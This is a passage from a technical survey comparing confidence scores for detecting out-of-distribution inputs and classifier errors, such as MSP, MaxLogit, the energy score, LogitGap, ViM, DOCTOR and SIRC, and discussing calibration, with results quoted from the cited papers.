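| (5, 5, 0) | 0.498 | 5 | 5.70 |

In the last row, the input strongly resembles two classes. Its MSP is about half that of the first row, its MaxLogit is the same, and its energy score is higher. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) explains that higher values of the other logits raise the energy score, lower MSP and leave MaxLogit unchanged. When MSP is close to 1, MaxLogit and the energy score are almost equal.

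The difference between logits and probabilities matters most when a classifier has many similar classes, because a familiar photograph's largest logit can stay high even when the probability is split among those classes. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with networks trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of ImageNet, and photographs of organisms absent from it. Average AUROC over ten groups of organisms rose from 54.6% for MSP to 63.2% for MaxLogit with a convolutional network, and from 53.7% to 61.9% with a vision transformer. On mammals, both scores were close to guessing, and MaxLogit was slightly worse than MSP with two of the three networks, although Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as better on every test collection.

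Networks that label every pixel of a street scene have a similar problem at the edges of objects. MSP drops there because two classes compete, while the largest logit can stay about the same as the prediction changes from one class to the other. Using MaxLogit instead of MSP raised AUROC for detecting strange objects from 87.7% to 89.3% on simulated streets and from 87.7% to 92.6% on photographs of real streets.

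Liu, Owens and colleagues give a different argument for using logits. The logarithm of MSP equals MaxLogit minus the energy score. Both tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In their example, a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar house number have MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

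The example is weaker than it looks because both scores rank the photograph higher, and AUROC and FPR95 depend only on rankings, not on the distance between scores. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022), which studies classifiers that sort users' requests by purpose, attributes the energy score's better performance to softmax scores crowding at high values for both known and unknown requests. The same objection applies here, since crowding alone does not reduce AUROC unless rounding turns close scores into ties.

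The benchmark results are better evidence. Liu, Owens and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 against six OOD datasets and found that the energy score lowered average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on the texture and house-number datasets. The energy score helped mainly at the strict threshold that FPR95 uses.

Liu, Owens and colleagues also argue that the energy score reflects how common an input is in the training data, because training raises the logit of the correct class. But adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the energy scores almost arbitrarily without changing the probabilities or the loss, so this relationship is at best a tendency of trained networks.

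Logits also do not reliably correct overconfidence far from the training data. *Know Your Limits* (2020) attributes unreliable OOD detection to the combination of piecewise linear networks, saturating functions such as softmax, and common measures of uncertainty. In Hein and colleagues' theorem, every logit eventually changes linearly as an input moves outwards. If any logit keeps rising, MaxLogit and the energy score rise without limit, so the input looks increasingly familiar. If all the logits fall, both scores correctly become very low, even as MSP approaches 1.

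### A detector trained on logits

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) trained a small network to predict from a classifier's logits whether the classifier was right. On MNIST, the largest logit averaged 16.5 for correctly classified digits. For adversarial digits, it averaged 10.8 with the basic iterative method, 8.8 with the fast gradient sign method and 3.4 with DeepFool. A plot of each input's smallest and largest logits separated correctly classified inputs from the rest fairly well, but a plot of the smallest and largest probabilities did not.

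The plots do not prove that softmax removed all the useful information, because probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹² look identical on a linear scale even though their natural logarithms differ by almost 14.

The table compares MSP with the trained detector for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. It gives AUROC in per cent.

| Inputs to detect | MSP | Detector trained on logits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wrong predictions | 67.6 | 69.8 |
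| DeepFool attack | 95.0 | 89.0 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 89.5 | 94.4 |
| Basic iterative method | 14.4 | 97.9 |
| Uniform noise | 85.6 | 99.9 |
| Pictures of clothing | 92.4 | 99.1 |

Besides using logits, the detector had the advantage of being trained on 700 examples of each kind of input in the table, while MSP needs no training. This matters most for the basic iterative method, where MSP's AUROC of 14.4% means attacked images usually had higher MSPs than ordinary ones. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 85.6%, and a detector trained on probabilities could have learned to do that.

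A fairer comparison would train two otherwise identical detectors, one on logits and one on the logarithms of the probabilities. Aigrain and Detyniecki say a main drawback of their method is that it needs examples of each kind of misclassification. Their detector also gained little on ordinary errors and did worse than MSP on DeepFool's adversarial examples, where the network's average MSP was only 54%.

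### LogitGap

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose LogitGap, the average difference between the largest logit and the next N − 1. They either set N to 20% of the number of classes or choose it using up to 100 familiar images and artificial outliers, which they make by blending the images' features and adding noise. They use only the top N logits to avoid noise from the least likely classes, as GEN does with its cutoff.

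Softmax preserves the differences between logits, so LogitGap can also be computed from the probabilities:

LogitGap = the average of ln(p₁ / pⱼ) for j = 2 to N,

where p₁ is the largest probability and the others follow in descending order. Over all five classes, LogitGap is 3.19 for vector A, (0.60, 0.37, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), and 1.79 for vector B, (0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10). It therefore ranks A as more familiar, as entropy does. Although its name refers to logits, LogitGap is a score of the softmax vector.

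Liang, Hou and colleagues compare logits of (0.5596, −0.9808, −0.9808) and (0.9783, −0.6311, −0.4976) to show what softmax loses. Both have an MSP of 0.70, but their LogitGap values are also nearly the same, at 1.540 and 1.543, which undercuts the argument. MaxLogit does distinguish them, because it uses the level of the logits.

The paper also gives a theorem that LogitGap accepts no more OOD inputs than MSP if the softmax temperature is above 2(K − 1), which is 1,998 for 1,000 classes. At temperatures this high, MSP ranks inputs almost exactly as LogitGap does when N includes every class. The theorem therefore does not explain LogitGap's advantage over MSP at ordinary temperatures.

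That advantage is clear in the three experiments below. Two used CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class, and the third used a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class version of ImageNet. Each cell gives average AUROC, then FPR95, both in per cent.

| Score | ImageNet, CLIP | ImageNet-100, CLIP | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
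| MSP | 77.2 / 78.8 | 90.4 / 49.9 | 89.8 / 37.2 |
| MaxLogit | 77.0 / 77.5 | 90.1 / 46.7 | 89.9 / 48.2 |
| Energy score | 74.8 / 81.6 | 89.1 / 52.5 | 90.0 / 48.3 |
| LogitGap | 79.2 / 75.2 | 91.4 / 44.2 | 90.6 / 34.9 |

LogitGap had the best results in all three columns, lowering FPR95 by 2.3 to 5.8 points compared with MSP. It needs only probabilities, so these gains came from using the softmax vector differently.

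The average logits suggest why. In the CIFAR-10 network, the largest logit averaged 9.02 for familiar images and 5.51 for house numbers, a difference of 3.5. The other logits averaged −0.12 and 0.84, so the gap between the largest logit and the average of the others was 4.5 larger for familiar images. Detection also depends on how much individual images vary, but removing the level of the logits helped here because it was slightly higher for the unfamiliar images.

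The CIFAR-10 results conflict with those of Liu, Owens and colleagues. Both studies tested textures, house numbers and scenes from Places365. On all three, the energy score had a lower FPR95 than MSP in the earlier study and a higher one in the later study. The studies used different networks and may also have used different conventions for FPR95. AUROC is the same under either convention, and the energy score's average AUROC was higher than MSP's in both studies, by 1.0 and 0.2 points.

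### Choosing logits for each network

Shijo and colleagues let the choice of logits depend on the network. Their method, Adaptive Top-k Logits Integration (ATLI), sorts each input's logits from largest to smallest and finds out which ranks are informative:

1. Create artificial outliers. Half are equal blends of two training images from different classes, and half are unlikely feature vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the training features.
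2. For each rank, measure how well the logit at that rank separates training images from the outliers.
3. Keep the best 10% of ranks, or 100 for ImageNet, in addition to the largest logit.
4. Give each chosen rank a plus sign if its logit is usually higher for training images and a minus sign if it is usually lower.
5. Standardise the logits, then add the average of the signed logits to the largest one.

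Shijo and colleagues tested ATLI on six ImageNet classifiers and six OOD collections. Its average FPR95 was 47.8%, compared with 54.5% for MaxLogit and 50.5% for GEN. Using ranks 10 to 80 for every network, instead of choosing ranks for each one, raised FPR95 to 50.2%. Reducing the sample of familiar images from 100,000 to 1,000 raised it by only 0.3 points. The choice of outliers mattered much more, with an FPR95 of 49.8% using only blended images and 59.3% using only the artificial features.

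With minus signs throughout, ATLI compares the largest logit with the others, much as LogitGap does, and most of the logits' common level cancels out. With plus signs, the level strongly affects the score. When Shijo and colleagues used all the logits, minus signs worked better for a ResNet-50d classifier and plus signs for MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones. The common level, which softmax removes, therefore seems to help with some networks and not others.

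### Information in the features

A network's features contain information that even the logits lack. The last layer multiplies the feature vector by a matrix of weights, and changing the feature vector in some directions has no effect on any logit. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment that used such directions to alter images until they no longer resembled any familiar class, yet the classifier stayed confident. If the logits do not change, no score computed only from logits or probabilities can detect the alteration.

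Wang and colleagues combine features and logits in a score called virtual-logit matching (ViM). They find the directions in which the training features vary most, then compute the residual, which is the length of the part of a new feature vector that lies outside those directions. ViM multiplies the residual by a constant, chosen so that the average scaled residual over training images matches the average largest logit, and appends the result to the logits as an extra class. The softmax probability of this extra class is the anomaly score.

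If the other logits are (5, 2, 0), an extra logit of 3 gives an anomaly score of 0.11, and a larger residual that raises it to 5 gives a score of 0.49. If the other logits are (15, 12, 10), an extra logit of 5 gives a score of only 0.00004. ViM's score therefore depends on the level of the other logits as well as the residual. It ranks inputs in the same order as the scaled residual minus the energy score.

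Combining features and logits helps because each misses different inputs. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a simple feature score separated textures from ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 95.5%, better than any logit score. Feature scores that ignored the classes did worse on plant photographs from iNaturalist, which require distinguishing similar classes. ViM, which combines features and logits, averaged an AUROC of 90.9% with the BiT network on four OOD collections, compared with 86.6% for the next-best method. In the GEN benchmark, which used BiT and the same collections, GEN averaged 80.0%.

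### Results across six classifiers

ViM has a smaller advantage in Shijo and colleagues' comparison. EfficientNetV2 is a convolutional network, like ResNet-50d and MobileNetV3, and the other three are transformers. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, averaged over the six OOD collections, with average AUROC in the last row.

| Classifier | MSP | GEN | MaxLogit | Energy | ATLI | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
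| ResNet-50d | 77.8 | 75.4 | 80.3 | 86.1 | 71.3 | 77.5 |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0 | 69.9 | 66.4 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 75.7 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 56.8 | 47.4 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 44.3 | 47.4 |
| ViT | 45.2 | 33.6 | 39.9 | 40.9 | 32.3 | 35.5 |
| Swin | 54.2 | 45.6 | 47.9 | 48.7 | 44.0 | 48.6 |
| Eva | 40.9 | 30.9 | 36.6 | 34.8 | 29.4 | 29.9 |
| Average FPR95 | 58.3 | 50.5 | 54.5 | 56.4 | 47.8 | 52.4 |
| Average AUROC | 82.1 | 85.3 | 81.9 | 80.7 | 86.9 | 86.7 |

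GEN uses only probabilities, but it beat MaxLogit and the energy score on five of the six classifiers by both measures. The exception was MobileNetV3, the network for which plus signs worked better in ATLI. GEN also had a lower average FPR95 than ViM, though ViM had a higher average AUROC. Much of the apparent advantage of logits over probabilities therefore disappears when the probability score uses the whole softmax vector instead of only the maximum, as in MSP.

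GEN may have benefited from being tuned earlier on four of these six collections, whereas ATLI's ranks were chosen using artificial outliers. ATLI beat GEN on every classifier, but it needs training images and access to the network's features. Its lead over GEN, 2.7 points of FPR95, is smaller than GEN's 7.9-point lead over MSP.

### When only probabilities are available

Many deployed services return probabilities but not logits or features. A user who receives the full vector can still calculate entropy, GEN and LogitGap. The user can also apply a different temperature T by raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results. The user cannot calculate MaxLogit, the energy score or ViM, because the vector does not contain L.

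Many services return only the few most likely classes or round their probabilities. Five classes are too few for GEN, which usually adds up 100 terms on ImageNet, or for LogitGap when it uses 20% of 1,000 classes. Rounding to four decimal places turns every probability below 0.00005 into zero, which makes the logarithms in LogitGap undefined and removes those classes from GEN's sum. Reporting more classes at higher precision could improve detection without revealing the model's logits or features.

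## Experiments on detecting the classifier's own errors

According to Chow's rule, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the best score for detecting errors if the probabilities are exact and all errors are equally bad. Nearly all experiments treat errors as equally bad, so the other probabilities can help detect errors in those experiments only if the estimated probabilities are inexact.

### Risk and coverage

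In selective classification, coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold for answering changes. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

Suppose a classifier gets two of ten inputs wrong. Score X ranks the two errors fifth and tenth from the top, and score Y ranks them seventh and eighth.

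| Coverage | Risk with X | Risk with Y |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Both scores have an AUROC of 75%, but their AURCs are 9.5% and 8.2%. Y is better for a user who wants the classifier to answer 60% of inputs, and X is better for one who wants it to answer 80%.

At full coverage, the risk is the classifier's error rate, so AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking quality. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) recommend it for this reason in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. In contrast, a method that changes the classifier can raise its AUROC by adding new errors that are easy to detect.

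### DOCTOR

*DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) uses the sum of squared probabilities, g = Σpᵢ², as a score for detecting errors. The score is 0.50 for vector A and 0.40 for vector B, so DOCTOR rates A as more reliable, as collision entropy does. If the probabilities are exact, the chance of error lies between 1 − √g and 1 − g, which is 29% to 50% for A and 37% to 60% for B. The actual chance is then 40% for both, so these bounds do not imply that DOCTOR should rank inputs better than MSP.

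The table compares the two scores when both are computed from the softmax vector alone. The last two columns give the percentage of correct predictions that the system rejects when it catches 95% of errors.

| Data | AUROC: MSP | AUROC: DOCTOR | Rejected: MSP | Rejected: DOCTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 94.0 | 18.2 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.9 | 87.0 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 84.9 | 84.9 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
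| SVHN | 92.3 | 92.3 | 38.6 | 38.6 |
| Amazon fashion reviews | 87.4 | 89.7 | 50.1 | 27.1 |
| Amazon software reviews | 67.3 | 68.8 | 86.6 | 73.2 |
| IMDb film reviews | 83.7 | 84.4 | 61.7 | 54.2 |

On images, the two scores perform almost equally well. DOCTOR appears much better on text, but the non-maximal probabilities cannot explain this. IMDb has only two classes, so both scores must rank its reviews identically. Granese and colleagues tested a second version of DOCTOR, (1 − MSP) / MSP, which always ranks inputs as MSP does. On fashion reviews it rejected 26.3% of correct predictions, even fewer than the first version. The differences on text may come from the range of thresholds tried for each score.

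DOCTOR improved when the researchers first altered each image slightly using the network's gradients. On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose to 95.2% for the sum of squares and 94.8% for the version based on MSP, so most of the gain came from altering the image. Granese and colleagues had no separate validation data and reported settings that gave favourable results on average, so the gains may look larger than those a user would see.

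### Learning which class pairs signal an error

DOCTOR treats all classes alike. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, instead learn a weight for each pair of classes. Their uncertainty score, Rel-U, is

Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

The weight dᵢⱼ is positive if classes i and j tend to share more probability when the classifier is wrong than when it is right, and zero otherwise. To find the weights, the method averages pᵢpⱼ over wrong predictions and over correct ones on labelled images, then subtracts the second average from the first. A setting λ balances the two averages, and negative results become zero. If every pair of different classes had a weight of 1, Rel-U would equal the Gini impurity and rank inputs as DOCTOR does.

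Suppose the pair of classes 1 and 2 has a weight of 1 and every other pair has a weight of 0.1. Rel-U is then 0.45 for A and 0.17 for B, so A is the more suspect prediction. Swapping A's probabilities for classes 2 and 3 lowers its score to 0.06. On CIFAR-10, the learned weights were high for cats and dogs, which the classifier often confused.

The table gives the percentage of errors accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions. In each cell, the first figure is for default settings and the second is for settings tuned on labelled images. Tuning covered the temperature, the small alteration to each image and, for Rel-U, λ.

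| Network and data | MSP | DOCTOR | Rel-U |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 32.7 / 24.5 | 31.1 / 21.5 | 32.7 / 18.3 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 45.1 / 41.7 | 44.4 / 41.5 | 45.7 / 41.5 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 25.8 / 19.4 | 24.3 / 14.3 | 26.2 / 14.1 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 42.9 / 38.3 | 40.0 / 34.9 | 40.6 / 32.7 |

Dadalto and colleagues compare the tuned versions of DOCTOR and Rel-U with both forms of MSP. Tuned Rel-U accepted 0.2 to 6.2 percentage points fewer errors than tuned MSP. With default settings, Rel-U did worse than DOCTOR in all four rows and no better than MSP in three of them. Using the whole vector therefore seems to help at this strict threshold, but only after tuning on labelled errors. AUROC was similar for all the methods.

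Rel-U was more useful when the classifier's probabilities were badly calibrated. On one such ImageNet network, DOCTOR accepted 76.0% of errors and Rel-U accepted 51.7%. Correcting the network's temperature was enough to achieve most of the same improvement, lowering DOCTOR's figure to 55.4%. Rel-U also kept some of its advantage on altered images. Its AUROC was 73% on CIFAR-10 photographs with severely reduced contrast, compared with 66% for DOCTOR, but both scored 90% on severely brightened photographs.

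### Comparisons on a wider range of data

Jaeger and colleagues tested more than ten scores on six image datasets. Besides ordinary test images, they used corrupted images, unseen subclasses of known classes, and new classes. The table gives some of their AURC results for convolutional networks, in per cent. For the last two columns, they used dropout to obtain 50 softmax vectors per image, then calculated either the MSP of the average vector or the mutual information.

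| Test images | MSP | Entropy | MaxLogit | Dropout: MSP | Dropout: mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs, ordinary | 6.23 | 6.27 | 9.02 | 5.26 | 5.35 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 7.02 | 7.70 | 8.76 | 6.70 | 7.69 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen subclasses | 23.0 | 23.4 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 22.1 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 28.9 | 30.8 | 31.2 | 26.9 | 28.2 |
| CIFAR-100 with new classes from TinyImageNet | 32.1 | 28.9 | 27.0 | 31.8 | 30.2 |

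Jaeger and colleagues conclude that, across a realistic range of failures, no method from the literature beats the softmax baselines, which include the dropout version of MSP. Entropy and MaxLogit beat MSP in the last row but not in the other four. On several other datasets, entropy and MSP were almost equal.

The study also shows that the best method can depend on the measure. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, a network trained to predict the probability of the true class, had a higher AUROC than dropout MSP. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, which gave dropout MSP the better AURC (6.70% compared with 7.27%; lower is better).

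Arithmetic precision can matter even more. When a vision transformer classified CIFAR-10 images, 32-bit rounding affected 82% of the softmax calculations. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised MSP's AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9%. A new score could therefore appear to beat MSP by several points only because the researchers computed MSP in 32-bit arithmetic.

More recent results on clean images support the same conclusion. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tested four convolutional networks on four datasets, training only the last layer for each task. Average AUROC for detecting errors was 87.6% for MSP, 87.0% for entropy, 80.4% for MaxLogit and 78.4% for the energy score. The gap between the two largest logits, which depends only on the ratio of the two largest probabilities, scored 87.4%. On retinal scans, entropy scored slightly higher than MSP (78.2%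 compared with 77.8%).

Features may offer more room for improvement. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, combine MSP with the residual part of the feature vector, which ViM also uses. They measure how far an image's residual lies from those of correctly classified training images in the predicted class. Across five networks and 385 tests on corrupted or unusual images, the combination matched or beat MSP 382 times on excess AURC, which subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking. The improvement was sometimes very small, with AUROC rising by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points for two versions of the same vision transformer.

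Shin and Kim argue that MSP misses information because, around any given image, it responds to only one of the transformer's 768 feature directions. Any smooth single-number score has the same limitation, so the argument alone does not show what MSP misses. That transformer also has more classes than features, so its full set of logits can preserve everything in the features. Their experiments are better evidence. Comparing features with the predicted class instead of all classes improved AUROC by 5.6 points when they used feature distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points after they added MSP, so MSP already contained most of what the comparison measured.

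### Ensembles and last-layer methods

Besides revealing disagreement, several vectors can be averaged to give better probabilities. In experiments on error detection, averaging helped more than measuring disagreement.

Dadalto and colleagues averaged the logits of five separately trained networks and then calculated MSP. For ResNet-34, the share of errors accepted fell from 25.8% to 14.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.9% to 37.4% on CIFAR-100. For DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100, it rose slightly, from 45.1% to 45.9%. Tuned Rel-U did better than the ensemble in all four tests while using only one network, although it learned from labelled errors, which the ensemble did not have.

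In the table from Jaeger and colleagues, dropout MSP beat mutual information in every row except the last. Mutual information had no consistent advantage on new classes, where it should be most useful. On wildlife photographs with new classes, its AURC was 21.8%, worse than the 17.5% for expected entropy, which ignores disagreement. Dropout could also make MSP much worse, raising its AURC from 6.3% to 30.4% when a vision transformer classified biomedical images from unseen subclasses.

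*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* compares the maximum softmax probability (MSP) with scores computed from altered copies of each image. For 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaging the predictions for flipped and slightly shifted copies raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 92.0% to 93.9%. In another group of 13 networks, averaging and MSP both gave 86.5%, while counting how often the predicted labels agreed gave 74.2%.

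Training several last layers on the same features requires much less computation than training several networks, but in the same study, an ensemble of five last layers raised AUROC only from 85.1% to 85.4%. One likely reason is that with fixed features the training problem has no separate local minima, so all five layers tend towards similar solutions.

Bayesian last-layer methods instead sample different last-layer weights that fit the training data. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with sampling the weights of the whole network. Both versions approximate the network as a linear function of the weights near their trained values. The last-layer version estimated uncertainty as well as the whole-network version in regression, classification and language tasks, and often rivalled ensembles of separately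 trained networks. It also used much less computation and memory.

Wilson and colleagues support this with a mathematical analysis of randomly initialised networks. The whole-network version had an advantage only when there were far more training examples than units in a layer, and in their experiments this advantage disappeared after training. They suggest that most uncertainty is about how a network uses its features rather than about the features themselves. The comparison supports the Bayesian method that needs less computation, but it does not show that sampling the last layer detects errors better than plain MSP.

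### Combining error and OOD detection

Many systems need to reject both out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, but some detectors do better on OOD benchmarks partly by giving those misclassified images higher scores.

In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis test a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. In one test, the energy score appeared better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images, mainly because it was better at separating them from images the classifier got wrong. It was no better at separating OOD images from correctly classified ones.

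Their solution, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), adds feature information to a softmax score. If S₁ is MSP and S₂ is a score computed from the features, then

SIRC = −(1 − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

The constant a is three standard deviations below the average S₂ of familiar images, and b is one divided by the standard deviation. An image with an MSP of 0.90 and an average S₂ scores −0.105, close to the −0.10 it would score on MSP alone. If its S₂ is instead five standard deviations below average, the score drops to −0.84, the same as for an image with an average S₂ and an MSP of 0.20.

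The table shows how well different scores separate correct predictions from errors and from nine collections of OOD images. Each cell gives AUROC, then the share of errors or OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions, both in per cent. The SIRC rows use the feature residual as S₂. For entropy, S₁ is negative entropy and the 1 in the first bracket becomes 0.

| Score | Errors | OOD images |
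|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4 / 52.1 | 91.0 / 43.3 |
| Entropy | 90.1 / 54.1 | 91.8 / 38.2 |
| Energy score | 82.1 / 69.8 | 92.1 / 35.3 |
| ViM | 80.6 / 78.1 | 92.3 / 38.1 |
| SIRC with MSP | 90.4 / 52.1 | 92.6 / 35.0 |
| SIRC with entropy | 90.1 / 54.0 | 93.4 / 30.1 |

Using entropy instead of MSP slightly worsened error detection but improved OOD detection, whether the score was used alone or within SIRC. The non-maximal probabilities therefore helped detect unfamiliar inputs even when combined with the feature residual.

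SIRC also limits the damage when the feature score is misleading. On colonoscopy images, the residual alone had an AUROC of 38%. ViM, which adds the residual to the energy score, accepted 44.6% of these images, compared with 14.2% for the energy score alone. SIRC with entropy accepted 18.1%, compared with 17.6% for entropy alone. Xia and Bouganis found that plain MSP did best when errors on familiar inputs mattered much more than OOD inputs, so the right choice depends on how common and how harmful each kind of failure is.

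### The optimal rule for mixed inputs

SIRC multiplies its two parts, so if MSP is exactly 1 the feature score has no effect, however unfamiliar the image. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, prove that the optimal rule adds them instead. It rejects an input when

(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − m) + c_out × r > c_in

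Here m is the true probability of the most likely known class, and r is the input's probability density among OOD inputs divided by its density among familiar ones. Rejecting a familiar input has a loss of c_in, accepting an OOD input has a loss of c_out, and a wrong answer on a familiar input has a loss of 1 − c_in − c_out.

Suppose c_in is 0.1 and c_out is 0.3. If r is zero, the rule rejects inputs with m below 0.83. If r is 0.2, the cutoff rises to 0.93, and if r exceeds one third, the rule rejects the input even if m is 1. When c_out is zero, the formula reduces to Chow's rule.

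The non-maximal probabilities do not appear in the formula, so they can help only by improving the estimate of m or by substituting for r, which is unknown in practice. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate m with MSP and derive r from an existing OOD score. The table gives their results for an ImageNet classifier, with equal numbers of familiar and OOD images, as the area under the risk-coverage curve in per cent. An accepted OOD image counts as three times as bad as a wrong answer. SIRC and the additive rule both use the feature residual.

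| OOD images | MSP | SIRC | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 22.7 | 21.1 | 19.1 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 23.4 | 19.8 | 17.0 |
| CelebA (faces) | 24.1 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| Colorectal tissue | 21.8 | 16.1 | 14.9 |
| iNaturalist | 19.5 | 17.5 | 16.2 |
| Textures | 22.0 | 21.9 | 25.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 20.3 | 20.1 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet-O | 32.5 | 32.7 | 37.8 |
| Average | 23.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 |

The additive rule did best on five collections and worst on three, so its average was almost equal to SIRC's. Its performance depended heavily on the estimate of r. When the researchers used the size of the feature vector instead of the residual, the rule did worse than MSP on all eight collections. But in a test with CIFAR-100, the same version beat MSP on all five collections, averaging 25.4% against MSP's 34.4%. A user without OOD examples could not directly tell which result to expect. SIRC is not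 optimal in theory, but it is safer when the estimate of r might be poor.

### Limits of clean test sets

Tests on clean images provide little information about confident errors, which users are least likely to catch. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, only about 15 of every 600 predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90 were wrong. The gap between the two largest logits detected errors among these confident predictions with an AUROC of 77.3%, well below the 87.4% it achieved across all predictions. A good overall result can therefore come mostly from detecting errors that already have low confidence.

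Tests on clean images also cannot show that a threshold will keep working when the data change. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compares five scores on one ResNet-18, at target error rates of 5% and 10%. It uses only clean images from the training distribution, and it warns against treating the results as evidence that the scores detect distribution shift.

Deliberate changes to the images can reverse the ranking. On 14 CIFAR-10 networks, MSP detected ordinary errors with an AUROC of 92.0%, but it distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 37%, which is worse than chance (50%). The attack changed each pixel value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

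## Calibration and prediction sets with coverage guarantees

A score can rank inputs well even when its values are wrong, but a system that weighs the harm of different mistakes needs accurate probabilities for every class. Calibration methods are designed to provide them. A doctor may instead want a short list of diagnoses that contains the right one at a known rate. Conformal prediction produces such lists from any classifier's probabilities, even if they are inaccurate.

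### Calibrating one probability or the whole vector

A classifier's top probability is calibrated if it matches how often the prediction is correct. For example, 60% of predictions with an MSP of 0.60 must be correct. Classwise calibration extends this to the probability of every class. Among all inputs for which the classifier gives class 2 a probability of 0.10, 10% must belong to class 2, even if the classifier predicted something else. Calibration of the whole vector is stricter. Among all inputs that receive vector A, (0.60, 0.37, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), 60% must belong to class 1, 37% to class 2 and 1% to each of the others. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) calls this strong calibration.

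In *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019), Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues construct a classifier that is calibrated for the top probability and for each class, but not for the whole vector. It outputs six probability vectors, each equally often. Each row below shows one vector, and each cell gives a class's predicted probability followed by its true frequency.

| Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
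|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.6 |
| 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.6 |
| 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.1 / 0.1 |

The top probability is 0.6 in all six rows, and the top class is correct 60% of the time across them. Class 1 has a probability of 0.1 in the first two rows, where it is correct 20% and 0% of the time, or 10% on average. The other probabilities also match the average frequencies, but none of the six vectors matches the class frequencies in its own row.

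This matters when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose missing class 1 has a loss of 10. For either of the first two vectors, a user would calculate an expected loss of 1 from ignoring class 1, but the true figures are 2 and 0. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose classifier assigns 0.9 to "no creature". The car might need to behave differently depending on whether the other 0.1 belongs to "person" or "animal", but a test of the top probability cannot detect an error in how the classifier assigns that 0.1.

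Testing the calibration of the whole vector requires far more data than testing the top probability alone. With ten classes and probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 92,378 possible vectors, about nine for every image in the CIFAR-10 test set. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes direct estimation as infeasible with many classes. It shows that the calibration error of the top probability is a lower bound on the error of the whole vector. A large error in the top probability therefore proves that the vector is badly calibrated, but the vector can also be badly calibrated when that error is small.

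A perfectly calibrated classifier can still be useless. For example, a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies is calibrated for the whole probability vector.

### Temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration

Temperature scaling uses the temperature T that minimises cross-entropy on held-out labelled examples. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which popularised it for neural networks, calls it the simplest, fastest and often most effective of the methods tested.

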